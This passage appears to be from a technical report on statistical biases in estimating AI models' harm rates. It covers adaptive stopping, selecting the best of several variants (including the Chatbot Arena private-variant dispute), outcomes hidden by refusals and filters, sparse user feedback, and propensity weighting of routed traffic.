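Stopping a comparison between two models once one is far enough ahead biases the estimates for both. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that drew alternately from two options and stopped once the first was far enough ahead, or after 200 draws. Over 10,000 runs, the first option's average came out too high and the second's too low, whether or not the two really differed. A company that stops testing a new model against the old one as soon as the new one looks clearly more harmful would exaggerate the gap in the same way.

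Ending a trial early because its record is clean has the opposite effect. Suppose a company plans to check 1,000 answers but stops if the first 100 are all harmless. If the true harm rate is 1%, 37% of trials stop early and record a rate of zero, while the rest check all 1,000 answers. Over all trials, the expected recorded rate is 0.67%, a third below the true rate. A launch process that requires a fixed stretch without incidents works much like this, and its final figure will tend to understate the model's harm rate.

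### Reporting the safest of ten models

Suppose a company tests ten models on 1,000 interactions each, and every model has a true harm rate of 1%. Each recorded rate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. By the normal approximation, the lowest of the ten recorded rates is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, so the safest-looking model has an expected recorded rate of 0.52%. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.55%. The worst-looking model's expected recorded rate is about 1.5%.

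This error is much larger than most of those caused by routing. In the earlier example, where UCB1 divided a million interactions between two equally harmful models, the bias was 0.06 standard errors. With more data, the error from choosing the lowest recorded rate shrinks in percentage points, and with 100,000 interactions per model that rate would average 0.95%. But the error stays at 1.54 standard errors, so an ordinary confidence interval around the chosen model's rate would be just as misleading as before.

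Real models differ in safety, so the lowest recorded harm rate partly reflects a safer model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the best measured result among several candidates overstates that candidate's true performance by $(1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa$ is 1.54 for ten candidates, as above. A further term, for error common to all the candidates, averages zero if the test set is fresh.

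If the ten models' true harm rates vary around 1% by as much as the sampling error does, $h^2$ is one half. On average, the lowest recorded rate is then about 0.32%, and the model behind it has a true rate of about 0.66%. The company has picked a safer model than average, but the rate it publishes is less than half the model's true rate.

A launch rule can cause the same error with only one candidate. Suppose a change to a safeguard raises the harm rate by 0.3 points, and the company measures its effect with a standard error of 0.3 points. If the company adopts any change that seems to reduce harm, it will adopt this one 16% of the time. Another calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* puts the average measurement error in those cases at about 1.53 standard errors, so the harmful change looks, on average, like an improvement of 0.16 points.

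### When the company does all three

The table can't show the direction of the overall error when a company uses the same data to route traffic, decide when to stop and choose which model to report, because the separate errors may have opposite signs. In the earlier example, a router shifts all traffic after one month to the better-looking of two equally harmful models. Each model's recorded harm rate is too high by 0.19 first-month standard errors on average, but the rate for whichever model the router picks is too low by the same amount on average. A company that reports only that model would therefore understate harm.

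This is essentially Shin and colleagues' objection to Nie and colleagues' theorem. Practitioners usually care about the options that the rule came to prefer. If they have read that adaptive data understate rewards, they may assume that a preferred option is at least as good as its record, then find that it does worse in use. For a harm rate, the mistake would be to treat the preferred option's recorded rate as a cautious estimate.

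Shin and colleagues proved that when the confidence-bound rule lil' UCB is used to find the best option, the net bias in the reported option's recorded reward is always upward. The rule stops once one option has been tried more than a set multiple of all the others' trials combined, and it reports that option. Its sampling pulls the recorded reward down, while its stopping and choosing seem to push it up. When the eventual winner has a better outcome, the rule gives fewer trials to the others, so the winner reaches the required multiple with fewer trials of its own and each of its outcomes counts for more in the recorded reward.

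Shin and colleagues simulated lil' UCB 10,000 times in each of three settings, with the options' true means 1, 3 or 5 standard deviations apart. In all three settings, the reported option looked better on average than it was. The error was larger when the options were further apart, because lil' UCB stopped sooner. They also ran greedy, confidence-bound and Thompson sampling rules for a fixed 200 rounds, and every option's average came out too low. They leave open whether other methods for finding the best option have the same bias as lil' UCB.

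### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Choosing which model to report affects capability scores too, and the best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, now known as Arena. Visitors to the site compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The ratings matter commercially. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

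*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models. The researchers found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the leaderboard site and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate vision leaderboard, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

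To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the paper gives two different figures for it, about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary and about 50 points from 20 in the detailed account.

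Arena replied that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores varied. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best variant.

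A rough calculation supports Arena on how much luck inflates a rating, giving effects far below 100 points. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is also unremarkable, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points.

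Arena's other defence is weaker, because fresh votes reduce the old error but don't remove it. If a variant starts 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, its rating is still nearly 7 points too high, assuming that all votes count equally. Although a better variant deserves a better score, a developer with 27 attempts can still overtake a stronger rival who had only one. The public also has to be able to use the variant that won. In April 2025, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick entry was customized for human preference.

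Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every private result and limit how many variants a developer could test at once, suggesting a limit of three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) and the later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* both let developers test several variants and receive the results privately.

After the dispute, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the current policy, any model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes, though the policy doesn't give a number. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will launch.

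Under the policy, nobody can pause or end the test of a public model once Arena starts it, but a developer can withdraw an unreleased variant at any time. The developer can therefore still drop a variant whose early results are poor.

### Correcting a winner's score

If all the candidates' results are public, an analyst can estimate how much of the winner's score is due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where it compared 173 models on 500 software tasks. The method repeatedly draws 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks the models again on each draw. It then subtracts the new winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw, averages these differences, and scales the average down to allow for the smaller draws. The draws are small so that chance outweighs the tiny recorded gaps between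 models that may really be equal.

The top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than the correction. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A company with the logs of all its candidate models could apply the same idea to harm rates by resampling each model's interactions.

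Outsiders can't do this when the losing variants are private. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden variants could have been tested without undermining a published lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are. On a fixed benchmark, near-copies get the same questions right and wrong, so testing more of them adds little chance of a lucky high score. In one set of calculations, 27 variants inflated the best score only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Similarity offers less protection on Arena, where each variant gets its own prompts and voters, and in deployment logs, where each model answers different requests.

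A single variant needs a lead of 1.645 standard errors to pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. For the best of 27 variants whose scores have a correlation of 0.56, Yang and Chen put the threshold at about 2.68. The top model on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, led by 2.61 standard errors, so it would pass the first test but not the second. Yang and Chen took the figure of 27 from Meta's testing on Arena, and nobody knows whether the top model's developer tested the same number.

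Hidden variants hardly matter for most of that leaderboard. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model was better than a close rival from another developer, and 391 failed even the ordinary test. For the rest, they suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers to say how many candidates they tested and to give evidence that they settled the list before seeing any scores. A company that publishes the harm rate of a model it picked from several could disclose the same two things.

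## Harms the log cannot show: refusals, blocks, handovers and silent users

Routing, stopping and choosing which model to report can distort a harm rate even when the log records the outcome of every interaction correctly. But many interactions have no recorded outcome, because an earlier decision prevented the outcome or kept it out of the log. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for the outcomes that are recorded.

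The standard example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can miss a court date or commit a new crime. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They wanted to compare an algorithm's predictions with judges' decisions, which may depend on things no file records, such as a defendant's manner in court. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the misconduct rate among those released understates what the rate would be if everyone went free.

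D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while advising a microlending company on whether a model could improve on its loan officers. The company had repayment records only for loans the officers had approved. These records showed whether the approved loans that the model would have refused went bad, but not whether applicants whom only the model would have approved would have repaid.

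Similarly, a developer can test a stricter filter on old traffic, but not a looser one. The answers a stricter filter would newly block have already reached users, whereas those a looser filter would newly allow were blocked, so the traffic contains no outcomes for them.

| Event | What the log lacks |
|---|---|
| The model refuses a request | An answer and its consequences |
| A filter blocks a finished answer | What the user would have done with it |
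| The system hands a task to a person | What the model would have done, and often how the task ended |
| An agent stops to ask a question | What it would have done without asking |
| A harmed user leaves without reporting | A harm that did occur |

The recorded harm rate for the system as it ran can be correct despite refusals and blocks, but even that rate is too low when harmed users leave silently.

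### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a filter blocks a share $b$ of outputs. Let $h_{\text{seen}}$ be the harm rate among the outputs that got through, and $h_{\text{hidden}}$ the rate that the blocked ones would have had. The harm rate without the filter is then

$$h=(1-b)\,h_{\text{seen}}+b\,h_{\text{hidden}}.$$

We can calculate $b$ and $h_{\text{seen}}$ from the log, but not $h_{\text{hidden}}$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the filter blocks 2% of outputs and 0.1% of the rest cause harm, the first term is 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.098%. The second term adds between 0 and 2 percentage points. Without the filter, the harm rate would therefore be between 0.098% and 2.098%.

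The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from 1989 onwards. Their width equals the blocked share, so ten times as much traffic wouldn't narrow them. For rare harms, they are wide relative to the harm rate. Here the upper bound is 21 times the recorded rate, even though the filter blocked only 2% of outputs.

A developer who wants to loosen the filter without removing it faces less uncertainty. D'Amour shows that, in lending, the width of the range depends only on the applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept. If a looser filter would release a quarter of the blocked outputs, or 0.5% of all outputs, between 0.098% and 0.598% of all cases would involve harm.

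The identity can also be used to find how high $h_{\text{hidden}}$ can be before the overall harm rate becomes unacceptable. Suppose the developer will accept a harm rate of 0.2% without the filter. The seen outputs contribute 0.098 percentage points, which leaves 0.102 for the blocked 2%. Removing the filter would push the rate over the limit if more than 5.1% of the blocked outputs would have caused harm. The developer may find it easier to judge whether $h_{\text{hidden}}$ is above 5.1% than to estimate it directly.

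The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be wrong, and that the required documentation may leave out the outcomes that matter most for policy.

### Why similar cases may not fill the gap

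An analyst could assume that the hidden cases would have turned out like recorded cases of the same kind. This works only if every kind of case sometimes gets through (the overlap condition) and, within each kind, whether a case gets through is unrelated to its risk of harm.

Automated blocks and human decisions tend to violate different conditions. D'Amour notes that analysts usually know every input to an automated system and can rerun it on old cases. If a filter blocks everything above a fixed score, the basis for each block is fully recorded. But no request above that score gets an answer, so overlap fails. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, there were few answered questions to use in judging the blocked ones.

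Overlap is more likely to hold when people decide which conversations to take over. One support agent takes over a conversation that another would leave to the model, so among similar cases, some are handed over and some are not. But the agent may have acted on a phone call that never entered the log, in which case conversations that look alike in the log differ in risk. Reweighting, which the next section covers, solves the problem when the system recorded the probability of each choice it could have made and none of those probabilities was zero.

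*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that overlap often fails for human decisions too. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so reweighting cannot show how they would have behaved if released. For such cases, the paper proposes treating the experts' consistent decision as the outcome.

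The method was tested on the first referral for each of 47,305 children to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data showed whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only for calls that staff chose to investigate. The method assumed that no placement would have followed a call that staff would investigate less than 5% of the time. This assumption made little difference to measured performance on the real data, probably because few calls fell below the threshold.

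The method depends on consistent experts being right, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may instead share a bias. The equivalent for an AI filter would be to count every consistently blocked output as harmful. That gives a figure close to the worst-case upper bound, and it assumes that the filter is correct, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

### Verification bias

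Medical researchers have already studied a similar problem, which they call verification bias. To measure how well a screening test works, they need to know which patients have the disease, but doctors perform the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly on patients with abnormal screening results. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found the bias in 54% of them.

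Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients.

| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among the biopsied | Estimated diseased in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, imaging found 50 of the 55 who had the disease, which suggests a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that a test finds) of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal images had a biopsy. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction scales the biopsy results in each row up to all the patients in that row, as shown in the last column. Imaging then finds 67 of 117 diseased patients, and its sensitivity falls to 57%. The prevalence of the disease also falls, from 48% among biopsied patients to an estimated 23% among all patients.

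If human reviewers mostly read the sessions that a classifier flags, the classifier will seem to catch more of the harm than it does. The same correction applies, but it becomes unreliable when there are few missed cases, and a good safeguard would leave few. In the medical example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 normal biopsies would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%.

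Suppose 98,000 unflagged sessions contain 98 harms and reviewers read 500 of the sessions at random. There is a 61% chance that they will find no harms, in which case the correction will estimate that the classifier missed none. If they find one, the estimate will be 196. A later section covers how to choose sessions for review.

The correction also assumes that only the screening result affected who got a biopsy. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how badly models can perform on untested patients when other information also affects who gets tested. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. Among those patients, the models predicted who would need a procedure to restore blood flow with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks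 a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Among untested patients, the same models scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death and other serious heart events within 30 days.

Different outcomes could explain some of that drop, but they don't easily explain a score below chance. Schubert and colleagues describe how selective testing could produce one. A patient with a normal electrocardiogram gets the invasive test only if symptoms, a blood result or something else worries the doctor. Normal readings in the tested group therefore often come with disease, and a model given only the readings can learn to treat a normal one as a sign of disease. In a simulation, reweighting patients by the model's own input didn't prevent this reversal. Reweighting by the true testing probabilities did, but these depended on information that the model lacked.

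An AI judge could learn the same false pattern. If reviewers open harmless-looking conversations only when an account has a suspicious history, the labelled examples will link harmless wording with harm. A judge trained on the text alone could then give its highest harm scores to ordinary users' conversations.

### Three ways to narrow the bounds

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a framework for choosing something between the worst case and the assumption that hidden cases resemble seen ones. For each kind of case $x$, they set limits on

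$$\delta(x)=h_{\text{hidden}}(x)-h_{\text{seen}}(x),$$

the difference that the recorded information doesn't explain. The full rate for that kind of case is $h_{\text{seen}}(x)+b(x)\,\delta(x)$, so limits on $\delta(x)$ give limits on the rate.

One option is to **assume a multiplier**. If blocked outputs would have caused harm at 1 to 20 times the seen rate, the rate without the filter in the earlier example is between 0.1% and 0.138%. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) did something similar for bail, testing a risk tool under several assumptions about how much more often detained defendants would have missed court. The multiplier is still a guess, and a plausible value for judges may be far too low for filters. If half of the blocked outputs would have caused harm, the multiplier is 500 and the rate without the filter is about 1.1%.

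Rambachan and colleagues therefore also look for the "breakdown" level, the size of the hidden difference at which a conclusion stops holding. They applied this to personal loans at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden differences, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for that gap to disappear, so that readers could judge whether differences that large were likely.

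Another option is to **grade the blocked outputs**. Suppose a judge marks 30% of them as harmful and is wrong in 5% of cases. The true share is then between 25%, if every error is a false alarm, and 35%, if every error is a missed harm. This puts the harm rate without the filter between 0.598% and 0.798%, a range one-tenth as wide as the original.

One approach in the framework for estimating harm in hidden cases assumes that a substitute measure, such as a judge's verdict, agrees with the true outcome as often in those cases as in seen ones. This assumption can be badly wrong when harms are rare. If 0.1% of released outputs are harmful, a judge that calls every output harmless is right about 99.9% of them. A developer who assumed the same accuracy for blocked outputs would estimate that 0.1% of those were harmful, whatever they contained. Experts therefore need to check the judge on a sample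 of blocked outputs.

Grading also works better for harms contained in an answer than for harms that result from it. A reader can see from the text that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, but not whether a patient took it. A refusal leaves no answer to grade. A version of the model trained not to refuse could supply one, but it may answer differently from the original.

A developer can also **compare reviewers of different strictness**. The bail researchers called their version of this method "contraction". If a court assigns cases to judges at random, a defendant whom a strict judge detained could just as easily have gone to a lenient one. Suppose a service likewise assigns requests at random to two filters, P and Q.

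| Filter | Released and harmful | Released and harmless | Blocked | Harm rate with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| Q | 0.4% | 98.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| Both together | | | | 0.4% to 1.1% |

Apart from chance differences, both groups of requests would have the same harm rate with no filter, so that rate must lie within both intervals. Q's results show that it is at least 0.4%, and P's show that it is at most 1.1%. D'Amour explains that combining intervals this way gives tighter bounds than the older method of using only the most lenient decision-maker, which here would be Q.

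Estimating a single harm rate requires a much stronger assumption. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study a formula that, with two reviewers, divides the difference in recorded harm by the difference in the share released. It requires that, among cases with the same recorded features, the reviewers' disagreement is uncorrelated with the risk of harm. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed to recover an exact rate overly strong. For filters P and Q, the formula gives 0.3 divided by 0.2, an impossible harm rate of 150%. The assumption clearly fails here because the filters disagree mainly about risky requests. With other numbers, the formula could give a believable rate that was just as wrong.

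Even the bounds require random assignment, and each request's outcome must depend only on whether its own answer got through. If managers give the hardest cases to the strictest reviewer, the reviewers' cases aren't comparable. If users blocked by one filter rephrase their requests until something passes, the outcome of one request depends on what happened to another.

### Feedback from a few users

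User ratings are missing for a different reason. Most users who receive an answer never rate it, and unhappy users may be more likely to do so. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested a correction for this bias on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored every answer. They counted answers scored below 7 out of 10 as bad, which made the true share of bad answers 37.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated answers only some of the time.

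In the simulation, satisfied users responded 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. Every rating was honest, but 74% were negative, about twice the true share of bad answers. Dividing the negative ratings by all answers instead gives 12%, which is too low because only 16.7% of answers got a rating. Public incident databases, covered in a later section, have a similar problem with missing reports.

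The correction groups answers by topic. For each topic, it estimates the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. It uses a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior beliefs about likely values. For topics with few ratings, the model also draws on data from the other topics. The correction then weights each topic by its share of traffic.

Each topic has only two counts, positive and negative ratings, but three unknowns: the share of answers that are good, and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. Suppose 5% of all answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. Half the answers could be good, with 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leaving ratings. Or 80% could be good, with rating rates of 6.25% and 50%. Both explanations fit the counts exactly, and more ratings wouldn't show which is right.

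Morandi and Viswanathan used priors on how users respond to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. They assumed that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with a wide margin around each figure. They also varied that ratio. The corrected bad-answer rate was 45%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 62%. Versions without these priors missed the true rate by 22 to 33 percentage points.

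| Highest response ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | Error of the raw ratings (points) | Error of the corrected estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The corrected estimate stayed within 4 to 13 points of the truth throughout. But when both groups responded equally often, the correction made the estimate worse, because it adjusted for a bias that wasn't there.

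The test was also fairly favourable to the method, because the simulated response rate of satisfied users averaged 7%, the same as the centre of the prior. In 50 further simulations at the ten-to-one setting, the interval contained the true rate every time. This shows that the method works when the priors are roughly right, but not how an operator would find such priors. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading them off a dashboard on the assumption that about half of all answers are good, and argue that the wide margins cover the error if the true share is between 30% and 70%. That range doesn't cover a harm that affects one answer in a thousand. The researchers also discarded the 49% of answers that didn't fit a clear topic, but in a real service serious harms may come from unusual requests.

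Users who leave also bias the estimate, because the log contains none of the interactions they would have had later. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10,000 users have a 10% chance of harm each week, the others have a 1% chance, and anyone harmed leaves for good. The harm rate in the first week is 1.9%. After ten weeks, about two thirds of the higher-risk users have left, and the weekly rate has fallen to 1.4% although the model hasn't changed. This happens even if every harm is recorded. To detect this bias, the developer has to follow everyone who started in the first week, including those who left.

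### Harder tasks for trusted agents

Users also decide which tasks an agent gets, and this can make a better agent look worse. At first, people may give a coding agent only small fixes and do the difficult work themselves, so the log contains little evidence of how the agent would have handled that work. As they come to trust the agent, they may give it more of the difficult work, and its recorded success rate can fall because the tasks are harder.

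Suppose an old agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a new agent succeeds on 98% and 65%. Easy tasks made up 80% of what users gave the old agent, but they make up only 40% of what users give the new one, because users trust it with more hard tasks.

| | Old mix (80% easy) | New mix (40% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | **86%** | 68% |
| New agent | 91% | **78%** |

The logs contain only the figures in bold, which show success falling from 86% to 78%. But the new agent's success rate is 5 to 10 points higher than the old agent's on either mix of tasks. A harm rate could rise in the same way even if the agent became safer on every kind of task.

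Trust can also lower the recorded failure rate, because a user who once read every edit and now accepts them unread will catch fewer mistakes. If the success rate holds steady, an analyst can't tell whether the agent stayed the same or whether the effects of harder tasks and lighter checking offset each other.

When an agent asks a question instead of acting, the log also doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted, as with the risky edits that Cursor's Composer avoided by asking. Suppose an agent stops to ask on 10% of tasks and succeeds on 90% of the others. If it had gone ahead every time, its success rate would have been between 81% and 91%, by the same worst-case calculation as for blocked outputs. A version that asks more often could have a higher success rate on the tasks it finishes alone without being more capable.

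Comparing agents on tasks of equal difficulty removes the effect of the changing mix of tasks if someone rates the difficulty before seeing the outcome and the rating captures what made users hold tasks back. If users kept some tasks from the old agent because of complications missing from the written request, tasks with the same rating will be harder in the new agent's log than in the old one's. Running both agents on the same fixed set of tasks avoids that problem, but the findings then apply only to those tasks, not to whatever users choose to delegate next.

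## Reweighting the log to recover each model's rate

A router that sends hard requests to its stronger model can leave that model with the worse record, just as users can when they save hard tasks for an agent they trust. But a router, unlike its users, can log the probability with which it made each choice. An analyst can use those probabilities to correct for the uneven routing.

Suppose a service receives one million queries, of which 90% are ordinary and 10% are risky. The router sends model A 10% of the ordinary queries and 90% of the risky ones, picking at random within each type. Model B gets the rest.

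| Model and query type | Answers | True harm rate | Recorded harms | Propensity | Harms after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 10% | 900 |
| A, risky | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 | 90% | 2,000 |
| B, ordinary | 810,000 | 0.2% | 1,620 | 90% | 1,800 |
| B, risky | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 10% | 4,000 |

In the raw log, A had 1,890 harms in 180,000 answers (1.05%) and B had 2,020 in 820,000 (0.25%). A looks about four times as harmful as B, although it is half as harmful on each type of query.

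Inverse propensity weighting gives each logged outcome a weight of one over its propensity. A caused 90 harms on the tenth of ordinary queries it received, so it would have caused 900 on all of them. It caused 1,800 harms on the nine tenths of risky queries it received, so it would have caused 2,000 on all of those. That makes 2,900 harms in one million queries, a rate of 0.29% on all traffic. The same calculation for B gives 5,800 harms and a rate of 0.58% on all traffic.

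With only two types of query, an analyst could get the same answer by calculating each model's rate within each type and averaging the two rates in proportion to each type's share of traffic. Reweighting the log becomes useful when the router uses many features of a query or changes its probabilities as it learns.

Weighting also changes how precise an estimate from a given number of answers is. B answered 820,000 queries, but its weighted rate has a standard error of 0.020 percentage points, about what 137,000 answers to randomly chosen queries would give, because more than two thirds of its weighted harms come from 400 recorded ones. A's 180,000 answers give about the same precision as 258,000 answers to randomly chosen queries, because the router sent A most of the risky queries and those cause most of its harms.

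### Why it works when the router learns

In the example the propensities never change. The method also works when they depend on earlier harms. Let $W_t$ be the model that answers query $t$, $Y_t$ the recorded outcome and $e_t(A)$ the propensity of A, which may depend on the query and on everything logged before it. The weighted estimate is

$$\hat h_A=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_t=A\}}{e_t(A)}\,Y_t,$$

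where $\mathbf{1}\{W_t=A\}$ is 1 if A answers and 0 if it doesn't.

Take one term of this sum and hold fixed the past, the query and $Y_t(A)$, the outcome if A answers. With probability $e_t(A)$ the router picks A and the term equals $Y_t(A)/e_t(A)$. Otherwise the term is zero. Its expected value is therefore

$$e_t(A)\cdot\frac{Y_t(A)}{e_t(A)}+\bigl(1-e_t(A)\bigr)\cdot 0=Y_t(A).$$

This holds for every possible past, so it also holds on average over all of them. Averaging the $T$ terms gives $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t Y_t(A)$, which is A's harm rate on all traffic. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however strongly the router reacts to harm.

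Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) give essentially this proof in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* and point out that the proof depends on dividing by a number fixed in advance. The raw rate instead divides by the number of answers A gave, which depends on A's early record.

Suppose a router chooses between two models that both have a 10% harm rate. It splits 10,000 requests evenly in the first month, then sends 90% of another 10,000 in the second month to the model with the lower observed harm rate. The first month supplies 36% of the favored model's answers but 83% of the other model's, so a first-month rate that is too high by chance raises a model's raw rate more than one that is too low reduces it. On average, each model's raw rate is about 0.06 percentage points too high. The weighted estimate gives the first month half the weight whichever model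 is favored, so these chance errors cancel on average.

The proof also shows that the running total of errors, each term minus its $Y_t(A)$, is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. If the company can stop collecting data after a harm, $T$ is no longer fixed and the average can be biased again. The next section uses the martingale to build intervals that remain valid in that case.

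### What the log must contain

The log must record the propensity that actually applied to each choice, because any error in it carries over to the estimate. Suppose an outage triggered a fallback rule that moved half of B's risky queries to A, while the log still listed B's propensity as 10%. B would then have 200 recorded harms on risky queries instead of 400, and its weighted rate would be 0.38% instead of 0.58%.

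True propensities, recorded by the router, reflect every feature it reacted to, such as the query's tone, so the analyst needn't know which features mattered. Propensities estimated afterwards from the share of each query type that went to each model can miss some of those features. A router's confidence score can serve as a propensity only if the router drew its choice with that probability. The propensity must also match the unit of choice, so if the router picks a model once per conversation, the weight applies once to the whole conversation.

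The second condition is overlap, meaning that every model had some chance of answering every kind of query. Suppose the router sent all risky queries to A. The formula would still produce a rate for B, but it would be only 0.18% because risky queries would add nothing to the sum. The log would support only the worst-case range, from 0.18% to 10.18%. We can detect this problem by adding up B's weights, which should total about one million, the number of queries, but here total 900,000.

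Many routers fail this condition by design. The greedy rule and UCB1 choose at random only to break ties, so each propensity is otherwise 0 or 1. Nie and colleagues note that weighting isn't readily applicable to such rules. One workaround is to estimate propensities from how often the rule chose each option in the past and to set a minimum value. Hadad and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee estimates with normally distributed errors. Accidental variation isn't random routing either. If GitHub's automatic mode switches models because one is unavailable, similar requests may go to different models at different hours, but the people who work at busy hours may also ask for different things.

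### Rare harms and the price of random routing

For a harm with rate $h$ and a constant propensity $e$, the standard error of the weighted rate is about $\sqrt{h/(eT)}$. As a fraction of the rate, this is $1/\sqrt{eTh}$, or one over the square root of the number of recorded harms. If a model causes harm in 0.1% of answers and gets 2% of a million queries, the log will contain about 20 harms. The relative standard error is then 22%, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.06% to 0.14%. Each recorded harm counts 50 times, and one more would raise the estimate by a twentieth. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take 100 harms, or five million queries.

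A company can ensure overlap by setting a floor, a minimum share of each kind of query that goes to each model at random. If A is the safer model, every query that goes to B because of the floor carries extra risk. The table uses the harm rates from the example and assumes that A answers all other queries.

| Share of queries sent to B at random | Harms recorded for B | Extra harms per million queries | Relative standard error of B's rate |
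|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29 | 15 | 19% |
| 2% | 116 | 58 | 9% |
| 10% | 580 | 290 | 4% |

The extra harms follow a simple rule. To estimate B's rate with relative standard error $r$, the log needs $1/r^2$ harms from B. A would have caused a fraction $h_A/h_B$ of these anyway, so the price is

$$\text{extra harms}=\frac{1}{r^2}\left(1-\frac{h_A}{h_B}\right).$$

This formula doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. If B is twice as harmful as A, a relative standard error of 10% requires 50 extra harms, whether the harm affects one answer in a hundred or one in a million. A rarer harm only increases the number of queries the company needs. Halving the standard error always quadruples the number of extra harms.

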